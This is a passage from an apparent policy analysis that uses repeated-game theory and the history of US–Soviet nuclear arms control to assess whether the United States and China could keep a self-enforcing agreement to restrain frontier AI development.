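Axelrod and Robert Keohane applied the theory to international politics in a 1985 article, *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*. They listed four things that make the shadow of the future effective: long time horizons, regular stakes, reliable information about what others are doing, and quick feedback when others change course. Advanced AI could make the stakes irregular, because a single round might be worth more than all the others together.

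Let w be the probability that a breakout (a breach meant to win a lead before the other side can respond) gains a decisive lead. Suppose first that the winner then gets T in every later round. With probability 1 − w the breakout falls short, the other side races back, and both get R. Breaking the agreement is now worth

T + δ[wT + (1 − w)R]/(1 − δ).

The agreement survives if this is no more than C/(1 − δ). Multiplying by 1 − δ gives

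C ≥ (1 − δ)T + δwT + δ(1 − w)R = T − δ(1 − w)(T − R),

and so

δ(1 − w) ≥ (T − C)/(T − R) = 0.318.

A chance w of a decisive lead weakens restraint in the same way as a shorter future, because the punishment arrives only with probability 1 − w. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, restraint holds only if 1 − w is at least 0.354, which means w can be at most about 0.65.

T is what a state gets from a round in which it races ahead. Permanent dominance could be worth much more. If a decisive lead pays 10 a round, the condition at δ = 0.9 becomes

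2.5 ≥ 0.1 × 3.2 + 0.9 × [10w + 1.0 × (1 − w)] = 1.22 + 8.1w,

and w can be at most 1.28/8.1, or about 0.16. In Gan's units, a payoff of 10 corresponds to valuing full strategic control at 12.5 times survival instead of four times. The table gives the highest value of w at which restraint holds, for different values of the lead and different degrees of patience:

| Value of a decisive lead per round | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
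|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Patience helps much less than it did without a decisive lead. Raising δ from 0.9 to 0.99 barely changes the limits, and if a lead is worth 10 a round, no amount of patience can sustain restraint once w exceeds one in six. Beyond that point a patient government has more to gain from a breakout than an impatient one, because it puts more weight on the years of dominance that follow. Gan cites a related result from 2000, in which the economists Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas showed that conflict can be an equilibrium between rational, well-informed parties because an advantage won today also brings future benefits.

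Such cases also occur outside AI. Fearon notes that tit for tat may not work for a power-sharing agreement after a civil war, because the faction that gains power can eliminate or permanently weaken its opponents with one defection, leaving them unable to retaliate. He makes the same point about any dealings in which the current outcome affects later bargaining power.

A decisive lead also makes it riskier to trust first. Suppose w is 0.5, a lead is worth 3.2 a round, and the victim of a decisive breakout gets only 0.6 a round afterwards. At δ = 0.9, holding back is still better than racing by 2.9 against a rival that follows the grim strategy, but it is worse by 2.2, rather than 0.4, against a rival that always races. Washington would need to be at least 43 per cent confident that Beijing was following the grim strategy for holding back to be the better choice, compared with 3 per cent when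 w was zero. The agreement would be an equilibrium, but two governments that distrusted each other might never start it.

So the doubts about decisive leads raised by Dung, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and others matter for whether any threat of retaliation can work, as well as for how attractive racing is in a single round. Nobody can measure w, and officials in Washington and Beijing may give it very different values. It also depends on what the agreement covers. One breach is unlikely to be decisive if both sides stop well short of systems that could transform military power, but it might be if they stop when each is months away from such systems.

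### What shortens the shadow of the future

The threat of later punishment loses its force if both sides know when the last round is. Rasmusen explains this by working backwards. In a prisoner's dilemma with twenty rounds, both players defect in the twentieth because nothing follows it. Both know this in the nineteenth, so cooperating can't win cooperation later, and they defect then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A random ending weakens the threat much less. If the game has a constant chance of ending after each round, the expected number of rounds left is always the same, however long it has lasted. But if the players know that it will end at some uncertain date before a fixed deadline, the expected number of rounds left falls as the deadline approaches, and the game behaves like a finite one.

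An AI pause with a published restart date might still hold, because the argument that cooperation unravels backward from a known last round is fragile in practice. Fearon gives that argument little weight, since small changes, such as making players unsure which round is last, can restore cooperation. Fudenberg and Maskin add that experiments and anecdotes suggest people cooperate in long but finite games. One explanation is that each player sees a small chance that the other will reciprocate even against its own interest, which gives both a reason to protect a good reputation until near the end. The argument also assumes that each state prefers to race in the last round, but in a trust dilemma both could hold back even then. The US-China trade truce has an expiry date, and the two countries have already extended it once.

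Changes of leader are a more serious problem. The US Constitution bars Trump from being elected a third time, and his successor might reject anything he signs. China has had no presidential term limit since 2018, but a new leader could change its policy too. The 2035 to 2040 pause in Plan A would have to survive at least one American presidential election.

If an agreement has a 10 per cent chance each year of collapsing for reasons unrelated to either side's compliance, after which both race, the effective δ falls from 0.9 to 0.81. With no prospect of a decisive lead, that is still far above 0.318. But an election can end an agreement without ending a technological lead. If a government still puts a weight of 0.9 on each later year of dominance, the highest tolerable w falls from 0.65 to 0.29, even though a lead is worth only 3.2 a round. With a 25 per cent chance of collapse each year,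 it falls to 0.12. A leader who cared only about the years before leaving office would discount the lead as well as the agreement, so the limit on w would fall less sharply. The most dangerous case is therefore a government that values its country's power far into the future but expects its rival's promises to be short-lived.

A belief that superintelligence is near works in a similar way. Officials who expect somebody to build it within three years may see those years as the last rounds of the game. They may also put w high, because a breakout would have less progress left to make. But superintelligence will arrive only if somebody builds it. If both countries hold back and no third party can build it soon, the two governments control how long the game lasts. The belief therefore shortens the shadow of the future only if they expect restraint to fail, and that expectation gives each a reason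 to race, which makes failure more likely.

The risk of catastrophe weakens the threat of later punishment by making the future less certain even under an agreement, but it also strengthens that threat by making mutual racing worse. If the payoff for mutual racing fell from 1.0 to 0.4, for example, the minimum δ would fall from 0.318 to 0.25.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supplies a simple example of the second effect.

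Any single round of the game in that experiment is a deadlock, in which each player gets 2 if both develop AI unsafely and 1 if both develop it safely. But unsafe development builds up a risk of losing everything at the end. Over the whole race, two players who are always unsafe expect 68 each, multiplied by the chance that they avoid the loss, while two who are always safe expect 59 each. Once the accumulated risk exceeds about 13 per cent, both would do better if both were safe, although unsafe development remains the better choice in each round on its own.

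The effect is larger if a catastrophe ends the game. In Gan's payoffs, a catastrophe wipes out only one round's gains. If it also wiped out all later gains, and the risks in each round stayed the same, mutual restraint would be worth 13.2 at δ = 0.9, and a breach that failed to win a decisive lead would be worth 4.8. Even a breach that was certain to be decisive would be worth only 11.4 if the winner had to keep running a 20 per cent risk every round. But if the winner could then slow down, cut the risk to 10 per cent and keep full control, its payoff would rise to 4.3 a round, and a breach would be worth more than restraint whenever w was above about 0.57. The choice therefore depends heavily on whether a government believes that it could win a decisive lead first and cut the risk afterwards.

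### When the game changes as it is played

These calculations all assume that the two sides face the same choice each time. Rasmusen defines a repeated game as one in which the rules stay fixed and only the history of play grows. In AI, the technology changes from one round to the next, and so does what an agreement can control.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates an international halt to dangerous AI development, and the paper is policy analysis with no formal model. It considers an agreement that bans training runs above a compute threshold, gathers AI chips in monitored data centres and restricts research that would undermine the threshold.

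Several developments could make such an agreement harder to keep. Chips could spread to places where inspectors can't find them. Better algorithms could reduce the compute needed for a given capability, by an estimated factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest of those rates, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need less than 4 × 10²⁴ after three years. Companies could also create a dangerous model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a small cluster can run it, and the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the largest open models take up only about one terabyte. Nobody has a reliable way to prove to another state that every copy is gone. Barnett classes algorithmic progress and the creation of dangerous models as almost impossible to reverse, chip smuggling as difficult to reverse, and a refusal of inspections as reversible.

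This weakens the forgiving punishments that make the theory attractive. The threat of a single round of mutual racing can deter a breach if the two sides can then return to restraint. But if that round produces a dangerous model, the retaliation may permanently end the cooperation it was meant to protect.

If both governments expect restraint to become unenforceable by a certain year, that year works like the last round of a repeated game, and each has a reason to race before it. Barnett argues that there are no clear points of no return and that governments may recognise one only after passing it. Uncertainty about the date weakens the last-round problem but doesn't remove it, because the chance that the next round is the last would still grow as the end approached.

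Change could also help restraint. Monitoring technology might improve, a serious accident might make officials value survival more, and the agreement itself would slow some of the developments that threaten it, especially if it covered research. Barnett recommends measures that would keep the option open without halting anything now, including tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few factories and exchanging information about data centres with rivals. In repeated-game terms, these measures would extend the period in which an agreement could still work. Each side would also learn how much compute the other has, so neither is likely to adopt all the measures without getting something in return.

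### How a long future can delay agreement

Patient governments have more reason to keep an agreement, but they also have more reason to bargain harder over its terms. Fearon argues that theorists of cooperation overlooked this because they modelled only enforcement. Before states can enforce an agreement, they have to choose one from many, and they usually prefer different ones.

His model has two phases. In the first, two states hold out for different deals, and neither gets the benefits of cooperation until one gives way. In the second, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the chosen deal, and any breach ends cooperation for good. The state that outlasts the other gets the deal it prefers in every future round, and this gain is worth more to more patient states. Each round of delay also matters less to them.

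The two unequal agreements described earlier show the size of this effect. The United States averages about 2.03 a round if it gives way and about 2.68 if China does. If it waits one more round, it loses about 1.03, because it gets only 1.0 from the race in that round. At δ = 0.9, waiting is worthwhile if there is at least an 18 per cent chance that China will give way in the next round. At δ = 0.99, a 2 per cent chance is enough. Fearon shows that, in equilibrium, more patient states hold out longer on average, and the expected delay grows without limit as the discount rate approaches zero.

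The delay can be short. In one of his examples, winning the dispute is worth 20 per cent more than losing it, and leaders discount the future by 10 per cent a year. Even in the least efficient equilibrium, they agree within a year about 63 per cent of the time. If they discount the future by only 1 per cent a year, under his formula that falls to about 10 per cent.

The main reply is that real negotiators can settle on terms between their two positions. Fearon accepts that if they can make any offer they like and know each other's preferences, standard models predict immediate agreement however patient they are. When each side is unsure how badly the other needs a deal, the models' predictions conflict. In some equilibria, a government with little need of a deal holds out longer to prove it. Trump's claim that the United States leads "by a lot" might be partly an attempt to show that it has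 little need of a deal, which would make the claim weaker evidence of his real preferences.

The standoff is also shorter when the agreement is temporary, because less is at stake. A one-year pause should therefore be easier to negotiate than a twenty-year one, although a short pause is harder to enforce if both sides treat its end as a last round. Rivals are more willing to compromise when delay does more harm. For AI, that harm could include a growing risk of catastrophe and the loss of options that Barnett describes, neither of which appears in Fearon's model.

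His evidence is suggestive but limited. He cites rounds of world trade talks in which governments made their main concessions only as a credible deadline neared, and border disputes that have lasted for decades. He concedes that leaders' discount rates are hard to measure and that negotiations drag on for many other reasons, such as technical complexity and domestic politics.

If two governments expect that neither would keep an agreement, they have no reason to bargain seriously. Fearon predicts that they will instead avoid talks, discuss how to make monitoring possible, or sign vague agreements for political purposes. The "joint guardrails" that Trump announced in November, with no published content, fit that last description, but they would also fit the early stage of a serious negotiation. A better test will be whether officials start to argue about specific limits and how to check them.

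A government may also refuse a bargain because it expects its bargaining position to improve. In June 1955, the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the bargaining power this gave the United States "should not be cheaply relinquished". Fearon thinks Dulles and President Eisenhower saw the arms race as costly but expected the Soviet Union to give way first, though some historians have concluded that American officials preferred an arms race to any agreement. An American official who expects chip controls to hold China back could reason the same way. This reasoning fails if China is catching up, or if the race is likely to cause a catastrophe before either side gives way.

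## Why the US–Soviet nuclear limits held without an enforcer

The Soviet Union did not give way in the arms race, though Dulles seems to have expected it to. By 1972 it had 1,618 silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), against 1,054 in the United States, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. Between 1972 and 1991 the two governments signed five main agreements to limit their nuclear forces. No outside body could punish a breach, and either government could leave at short notice by declaring that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk.

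| Agreement | Main limits on each side | How each side checked | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Two missile-defence sites, later one, with up to 100 interceptors each | Satellites and other remote monitoring | Until the United States withdrew in 2002 |
| SALT I Interim Agreement (1972) | A freeze on ICBM silos and a cap on submarine launch tubes | Satellites and other remote monitoring | Five years, and then by matching pledges |
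| SALT II (1979) | Ceilings on missile launchers and heavy bombers | Satellites and other remote monitoring | Never in force, but a basis for restraint until 1986 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites and on-site inspections | Until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating |
| START I (1991) | 1,600 missiles and bombers, and 6,000 warheads under agreed counting rules | Satellites, data exchanges and on-site inspections | Until 2009, with New START as its successor |

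### What kept each bargain

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defences because each side relied on a second-strike force, meaning weapons that could survive a surprise attack and still hit back. If one side could shield its whole territory, it might hope to strike first and stop whatever the other had left, so the other would build more missiles to overwhelm the shield. The treaty text, reprinted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, allowed each side to defend its capital and one missile field at least 1,300 kilometres away. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site each.

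Neither side wanted the arms race that would follow if the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty collapsed, and neither had missile defences good enough to make breaking the treaty very tempting. The United States opened its one missile-defence site, in North Dakota, in 1975 and closed it within months.

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) also produced the Interim Agreement on offensive weapons. It barred new ICBM silos after 1 July 1972 but let the Soviet Union finish those it was already building. Each side could add submarine launch tubes up to a ceiling if it scrapped older launchers. The agreement did not limit bombers or the number of warheads on each missile, and according to the encyclopaedia entry *SALT Treaties*, it was not significant as an arms control measure. It also had no mechanism for dealing with non-compliance, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference page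 *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*. Days before the agreement expired in October 1977, the United States announced that it would keep to the limits if the Soviet Union did the same, and Moscow made a similar announcement two days later.

SALT II is the clearest example of a self-enforcing bargain among the five, because it never had legal force. President Jimmy Carter signed it in 1979 and then asked the Senate not to act on it. In 1980 he and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, each promised to observe it as long as the other did, according to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. Ronald Reagan, who had called the treaty "fatally flawed" as a candidate, made a similar pledge in 1982. His spokesman said the United States would keep observing it after the date it would have expired, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Honor Terms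 of SALT II Pact After It Expires*.

The SALT limits required little sacrifice from the United States for several years. It added about 2,000 warheads after the negotiations ended in 1979 and did not reach a SALT II limit until 1985, when it was about to launch another submarine armed with multiple-warhead missiles, according to The New Republic's *Why to Comply*. Reagan chose to dismantle an older submarine to stay within the limit (Reagan Library, 1985). In May 1986 he announced that SALT would no longer determine American force levels, citing Soviet violations. The limits therefore lasted about a year after they began to require a visible sacrifice, although his complaints about Soviet conduct make it hard to know how much the sacrifice influenced his decision.

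The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty went much further. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet. Inspectors visited bases and watched the destruction, and each side kept a permanent team outside a missile plant in the other's country. Hiding a few missiles would have gained either side very little, since both still had thousands of long-range warheads that could reach the same targets.

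The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) then cut the long-range forces themselves. The two sides were to make the cuts over seven years, in phases of three, two and two years, so each could watch the other make one set of cuts before completing the next. The Soviet Union dissolved five months after the treaty was signed. Russia then had little money for a new build-up, and the United States helped pay to dismantle the old weapons.

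### Why cheating would have gained little

The most common explanation for this record is that both sides had secure second-strike forces. Once each could destroy the other even after absorbing an attack, more warheads added little to its safety or power. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft on technology races, compares this with shipbuilding, where one more ship matters less when two navies have a hundred ships each than when they have one each.

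Gan's numbers give a sense of how much this matters. Leave out the risk of catastrophe, and suppose that a state that builds up alone takes an amount x of strategic control from its rival. Each state gets 1 + 2 − 0.2 = 2.8 if both hold back and 1 + 2 − 0.8 = 2.2 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2.2 + x, and one that holds back alone gets 2.8 − x. If x is below 0.6, which is the extra cost of racing, each state does better to hold back whatever the other does, and the game is harmony. If x is above 0.6, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and the condition for the grim strategy to work, δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R), becomes

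δ ≥ (x − 0.6)/x = 1 − 0.6/x.

If x is 0.8, a δ of 0.25 is enough. If x is 2, so that a lone racer takes everything, δ has to be at least 0.7.

Neither government behaved as if x were below 0.6. Soviet ballistic missile warheads grew from about 7,000 in 1979 to more than 9,000 in 1986, according to a statement by Reagan (Reagan Library, 1986). Reagan also wanted to make American ICBMs better able to survive an attack, which implies that he thought additional Soviet warheads could still be dangerous. Diminishing returns did not stop the two sides from building, but they made a secret build-up unlikely to be decisive, so a government that found one had time to respond. A nationwide missile defence could have undone this by making second-strike forces unreliable, and in that sense the ABM Treaty protected the condition on which the other limits depended.

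Satellites let each side check the other's compliance without its permission. Both SALT I agreements protected these "national technical means" of monitoring, which also included radar and the interception of test signals. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or impede it by deliberate concealment. The Interim Agreement exempted existing construction practices, so neither side had to start building in the open (text reproduced in Aerospace Corporation, 2021). The promise not to interfere was largely self-enforcing, since a government that blinded its rival's satellites could expect retaliation against its own.

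Reliance on satellites also affected what the two sides limited. They could count silos from above but not the warheads inside a missile, so the SALT agreements limited launchers, and both sides put more warheads on each missile. The standard for verification was never complete certainty. According to *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993), a study by two international lawyers, Carter administration officials wanted to be able to detect a significant evasion in time to respond effectively. Verifying warhead limits and the destruction of missiles required inspectors, which Moscow accepted only in the late 1980s. When it agreed to almost unlimited inspection in 1987, the United States backed away from its own demand for such access.

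The ABM Treaty set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where officials from both sides could ask about ambiguous activity and volunteer information. It could not impose sanctions (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017). In one dispute, the United States had put opaque shelters over its missile silos while modifying them, despite the promise not to use deliberate concealment. The two governments settled it by banning such shelters in SALT II. According to commentary reprinted by the Federation of American Scientists, every American complaint in the commission ended with the Soviet activity stopping or with a satisfactory explanation. That claim is hard to reconcile with Reagan's 1986 statement, which lists several unresolved complaints, and it probably fits the 1970s better.

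Nuclear forces also took years to build, and satellites could watch the work on a silo field, a submarine or a large radar. The ABM Treaty took advantage of this by requiring each country to put new early-warning radars along its borders, facing outwards, where they would be little use for defending the interior. A radar in the wrong place would give the other side years of warning, so neither side had much to gain by moving first.

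### What compliance proves

Lawyers and political scientists have argued over how much credit the treaties deserve. Chayes and Chayes assume that states tend to comply with the agreements they sign. Governments lack the time to recalculate the costs and benefits of every promise, so officials usually follow the rule. States also shape treaties to suit their interests before signing them, and most accept that they ought to keep them. Chayes and Chayes think that when states fall short, it is less often because they decided to cheat than because the text is ambiguous, they lack money or expertise, or change takes time. They concede that nobody can prove statistically that states tend to comply.

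Chayes and Chayes consider the alleged Soviet violations of the US–Soviet treaties contestable, apart from a radar at Krasnoyarsk that Moscow eventually admitted was illegal. For example, SALT II allowed each side only one new type of ICBM, and the United States counted a missile it called the SS-25 as a second. Moscow insisted that the missile was a permitted modernisation of the older SS-13, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*. Washington stayed in the ABM Treaty throughout these disputes, and Chayes and Chayes infer that it was willing to tolerate marginal breaches as long as neither side deployed a nationwide defence.

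Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is usually high but doubt that it reveals much about cooperation. They argue that governments can keep nearly all their promises by promising little, just as a school orchestra can rehearse less without making more mistakes if it plays easier music. They propose judging agreements by depth, the extent to which an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

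Deeper agreements also need stronger punishments. In one example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. As the cuts get larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the agreement. The threat of a two-period punishment can sustain a 5 per cent cut. Even the threat of a permanent return to high tariffs can sustain a cut of no more than about 37 per cent, with a discount factor of 0.95. The figures depend on the example's assumptions, but the pattern follows from the logic of repeated games.

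SALT I and SALT II look weak when judged by depth. Downs and colleagues point out that SALT I's Interim Agreement froze ICBM launchers at existing levels while leaving both sides free to improve them. SALT II allowed the number of ICBMs with multiple warheads to grow by 40 per cent between signing and 1985, and total nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent. Reagan, who disliked the treaty for very different reasons, made the same complaint. SALT II allowed each side 820 launchers for such ICBMs, when the United States had 550 and the Soviet Union about 600.

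Downs and colleagues also cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which they say scholars regard as the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made. It also had the most compliance problems. Two converted American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons, above the 33,000-ton limit for conversions, and Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded their announced size by 20 per cent. Downs and colleagues doubt that ambiguity in the treaty or a lack of capacity to comply could explain such violations.

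The ABM Treaty is a harder case for them. It required little in the 1970s, when neither side had a defence it badly wanted, but by the mid-1980s Reagan wanted to develop one based in space. Congress insisted that testing conform to the traditional reading of the treaty, and a legal unit in the Defense Department reviewed each planned test against internal rules. So the treaty constrained a government that wished to do otherwise, as Chayes and Chayes would predict. But part of their explanation is that a Soviet defence built in breach of the treaty would have provoked a broad, hostile American reaction, whereas one built without any treaty would have drawn a limited response. That is a threat of punishment by the rival, so this part of their account is compatible with the theory of self-enforcing agreements.

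The INF Treaty and START I were deeper. START I cut delivery vehicles by about 30 per cent and warheads by about 40 per cent, although *Arms Control's Enduring Worth*, an article written before the treaty was finished, estimated that it would leave arsenals about as large as they were when the talks began in 1982. Downs and colleagues hesitate to count either treaty as deep cooperation, because doing so means comparing behaviour under the treaties with that of a Soviet Union that no longer existed. They say nobody would measure NATO's achievements by comparing Germany's behaviour during the Second World War with its behaviour afterwards.

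That objection is stronger for START I than for the INF Treaty. The Soviet Union had destroyed its intermediate-range missiles before it collapsed, although its foreign policy had already changed greatly under Mikhail Gorbachev. START I also supports Chayes and Chayes's point about capacity. They worried that the Soviet successor states might lack the skills and money to dismantle their weapons, and American aid did more to address that problem than any threat could have.

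On balance, the nuclear record supports Downs and colleagues for the 1970s and is ambiguous after that. It offers little evidence that two hostile governments will keep a limit that requires them to give up a lot. A pause in frontier AI development would be deep by their definition, because both countries are now investing heavily to advance it. A compute ceiling set above anything either country planned to train would be much easier to keep, but compliance with it would be little evidence that they would keep a pause.

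### How well the comparison fits AI

A standing commission is probably the easiest feature to copy. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" could become one if the two governments gave it agreed rules to interpret. It would need to work faster than the US–Soviet commission, because the ABM Treaty provided for a formal review only every five years, and AI developers release several generations of models in that time.

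The fear of accidents that the US and the Soviet Union shared also applies to AI. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, compares the risk of an accidental nuclear war with the risk of advanced AI systems acting in ways their makers did not intend. But he doubts that either the US or China would give up AI tools with military or intelligence value, such as those that find unknown software flaws to attack.

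Only some of the monitoring used for the US–Soviet limits would work for AI. Satellites can find large data centres, which take many months to build and use a lot of electricity, and states would give up little by promising not to hide them or interfere with the satellites. But satellite images don't show what the chips inside are doing. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem with warheads inside missiles, and didn't agree on inspections until 1987, fifteen years after SALT I. An AI agreement that limited training would need inspections from the start, and American reluctance in 1987 suggests that a state that wants to inspect others may also dislike being inspected.

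Slow construction protects an AI agreement less than it protected the missile limits. A new missile silo is clear evidence of a build-up because silos have no civilian use. A data centre that serves ordinary customers can switch to training a forbidden model without any visible change, and better algorithms require no construction.

Private companies do most frontier AI development, which creates a difficulty that the nuclear treaties never had. Chayes and Chayes distinguish treaties that govern what states themselves do, such as the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, from those that require a state to control private behaviour, such as limits on sulphur dioxide. Only states test nuclear weapons, so each government could comply by not testing. To comply with an AI agreement, Washington and Beijing would have to regulate their companies effectively. If either failed, the other might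 not be able to tell whether it had regulated poorly or cheated.

The comparison between AI and nuclear arsenals is weakest on the returns to racing. Stafford and Trager argue that a race to transformative AI resembles the race to build the first nuclear weapon more than the later race to pile up warheads. A state gains little from being close to a bomb, but its position changes as soon as it has one. They expect returns to near-term AI research to diminish, but less sharply than returns to warheads, because each advance opens new uses. In the long run, they think returns could rise steeply if a system became able to improve itself. This argument is theoretical, and they acknowledge that returns to self-improvement might also diminish severely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts about decisive leads also suggest that returns may not rise steeply. Still, a government cannot count on diminishing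 returns to AI as the superpowers could with warheads.

The difference is large in Gan's numbers. With x at 0.8, a δ of 0.9 and no risk of catastrophe, restraint holds as long as the chance that a breakout wins a permanent lead is no more than 72 per cent. With x at 2, the limit falls to 22 per cent. Restoring Gan's risks of catastrophe raises it to the 65 per cent calculated earlier, because mutual racing becomes much worse. Fear of a shared catastrophe would therefore have to play much of the role for AI that secure second-strike forces played for nuclear weapons, and it can do so only if both governments believe in the danger.

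The United States and the Soviet Union never restrained a race of the first kind. The Soviet Union rejected a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy and tested its own bomb in 1949. The SALT agreements came more than twenty years later, when both sides had large arsenals that could survive an attack.

The ABM Treaty was unusual among US–Soviet nuclear limits because it covered a technology that might one day have given one side a decisive advantage. The two sides could agree to it partly because neither yet had a missile defence that worked well, so neither was giving up a lead it expected to win soon. A comparable limit on AI would have to be agreed before either government believes it is close to a system that would let it dominate the other.

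## Agreements between a leader and a laggard

The earlier worked examples mostly gave the United States and China the same payoffs. In practice the United States is ahead, so an agreement has to satisfy both a leader that could carry on developing AI and a laggard that may stay behind for as long as the agreement lasts. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, thinks a perceived need to keep a lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who controls the pace of frontier AI.

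Gan's payoffs can show why the terms matter. Suppose that in a race the United States would expect 3 of the 4 units of strategic control and China 1, instead of 2 each. Mutual racing then pays the United States 0.6 × (1 + 3) − 0.8 = 1.6 and China 0.6 × (1 + 1) − 0.8 = 0.4. Suppose too that either state could still take all 4 units by racing alone, for a payoff of 3.2. An agreement could divide control in several ways, and each division sets a different minimum discount factor for the grim strategy to deter a breach:

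| Units of control under the agreement (US : China) | US payoff | China's payoff | Lowest δ for the US | Lowest δ for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 : 2 (equal terms) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 2.2 : 1.8 | 2.68 | 2.32 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| 3 : 1 (the gap frozen) | 3.4 | 1.6 | None needed | 0.57 |

The United States, as the leader, has more reason than China to cheat on an agreement with equal terms, while only China has reason to cheat on one that freezes the gap between them. The terms that are easiest for both countries to keep give the United States a little more than half, which is less than it would expect to get from a race.

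The leader accepts less because stopping makes a catastrophe less likely. Without that risk, the United States would get 3.2 from racing and 2.8 from equal restraint, so it would refuse equal terms. It would still accept a frozen gap, which would give it 3.8. So a leader that doubts the danger will stop only if it can keep most of its lead.

China's figures depend on the assumption that it could take everything by racing while the United States held back. If racing alone would only bring China level, it would get 1.6, the same as under the frozen agreement, and would gain nothing by cheating. Information about the gap could therefore matter a lot. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) notes that a state that learns it is far behind may give up the race, which lowers the risk of disaster, while a state that overestimates its rival may neglect safety to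 keep up.

### Why a leader's promise may be worth little

These calculations assume that the two states' relative strength stays the same. If it changes, the stronger state may no longer want to keep its earlier bargain. Scholars of international relations call this a commitment problem. Fearon described three versions in 1995: a preventive war against a rising power, a pre-emptive attack when striking first brings an advantage, and a dispute over something that affects future bargaining power, such as the Golan Heights.

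*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) traces three kinds of commitment problem to large, rapid shifts in power. To avoid a fight, a state that is weak now but growing stronger has to promise its rival at least as much as the rival could get by using its power today. Once the growing state is strong, it may want to break that promise, and it certainly will if the shift is large and rapid enough. The rival foresees this and acts while it can. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both states would prefer a reliable guarantee to a damaging fight, but both know that any promise would be worthless once the rising state dominated.

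China's bargaining power in AI may be temporary. It can still hope to catch up, and it could try to sabotage American data centres, but it may lose both options if the American lead grows. Suppose that a race today would be even and would give China a payoff of 1.0 a round. An agreement would give it 2.5 a round until the United States gained an unassailable lead, perhaps through research that the agreement didn't cover, and 0.6 a round after that. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, racing now is worth 10 to China. The agreement is worth 7.9 if it lasts one round, 9.6 if it lasts two and 11.1 if it lasts three. China should therefore accept only if it expects at least three rounds before the United States gains that lead.

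Greater patience makes this worse. At δ = 0.99, China would need 24 rounds, because it would give more weight to the years of subordination. *Commitment and conflict*, a dissertation that models shifts in power over many periods, similarly concludes that even relatively slow shifts can cause preventive war.

### Sharing technology in return for restraint

Stafford and Trager propose a bargain designed to keep the laggard's bargaining power alive. The leader shares some of its discoveries, and the laggard forgoes the dangerous line of research. In their model, two states hold stocks of basic AI knowledge, counted in whole units, and the leader starts at least one unit ahead. Each period has four steps:

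1. Each state decides whether to do research, at a cost of 1.
2. Research produces a discovery with some probability. Separately, it may cause a failure, such as an accident, which harms both states.
3. Both learn whether either has reached "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. Nobody knows in advance how much knowledge it requires.
4. The more advanced state chooses how much knowledge to share. Shared knowledge brings no new risk of failure, because the leader has already tested it.

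Each period, a unit of knowledge gives each state half its value if both have it, or gives the leader its full value if only the leader has it. In every period after the first state reaches transformative AI, that state receives a benefit and the other suffers a loss.

Without an agreement, the leader and the laggard may race until one wins, or the laggard may drop out once it falls far enough behind. Under an agreement, the laggard does no research, and the leader gives it one older unit of technology after each new discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the terms, both return permanently to what they would have done without an agreement. The leader is guaranteed to win and faces fewer accidents, and the laggard keeps gaining technology without paying for research.

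A leader may not be able to buy a laggard's restraint with regular payments. While the laggard holds back, the leader moves further ahead and a race threatens it less, until it could stop paying without consequences. The laggard foresees this and plans to resume racing before then. The leader, foreseeing that, would stop paying sooner, and by the same reasoning the deal collapses before it starts. A single large payment fails too, since the laggard can take the money and race anyway. Sharing knowledge avoids the problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to race if the leader stops sharing.

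Payments work in some cases where sharing doesn't, but sharing has the advantage when basic discoveries come quickly and transformative AI is probably a long way off. It therefore matters what the leader offers. Clare, Manning and Dennis's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* distinguishes sharing resources, access and profits. A share of profits is a payment. Access to a model that runs on the leader's servers resembles one, because the leader can withdraw it and the laggard learns little about how to build its own. Resources such as chips would do more to preserve the laggard's threat.

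#### Why the gap can be too small or too large

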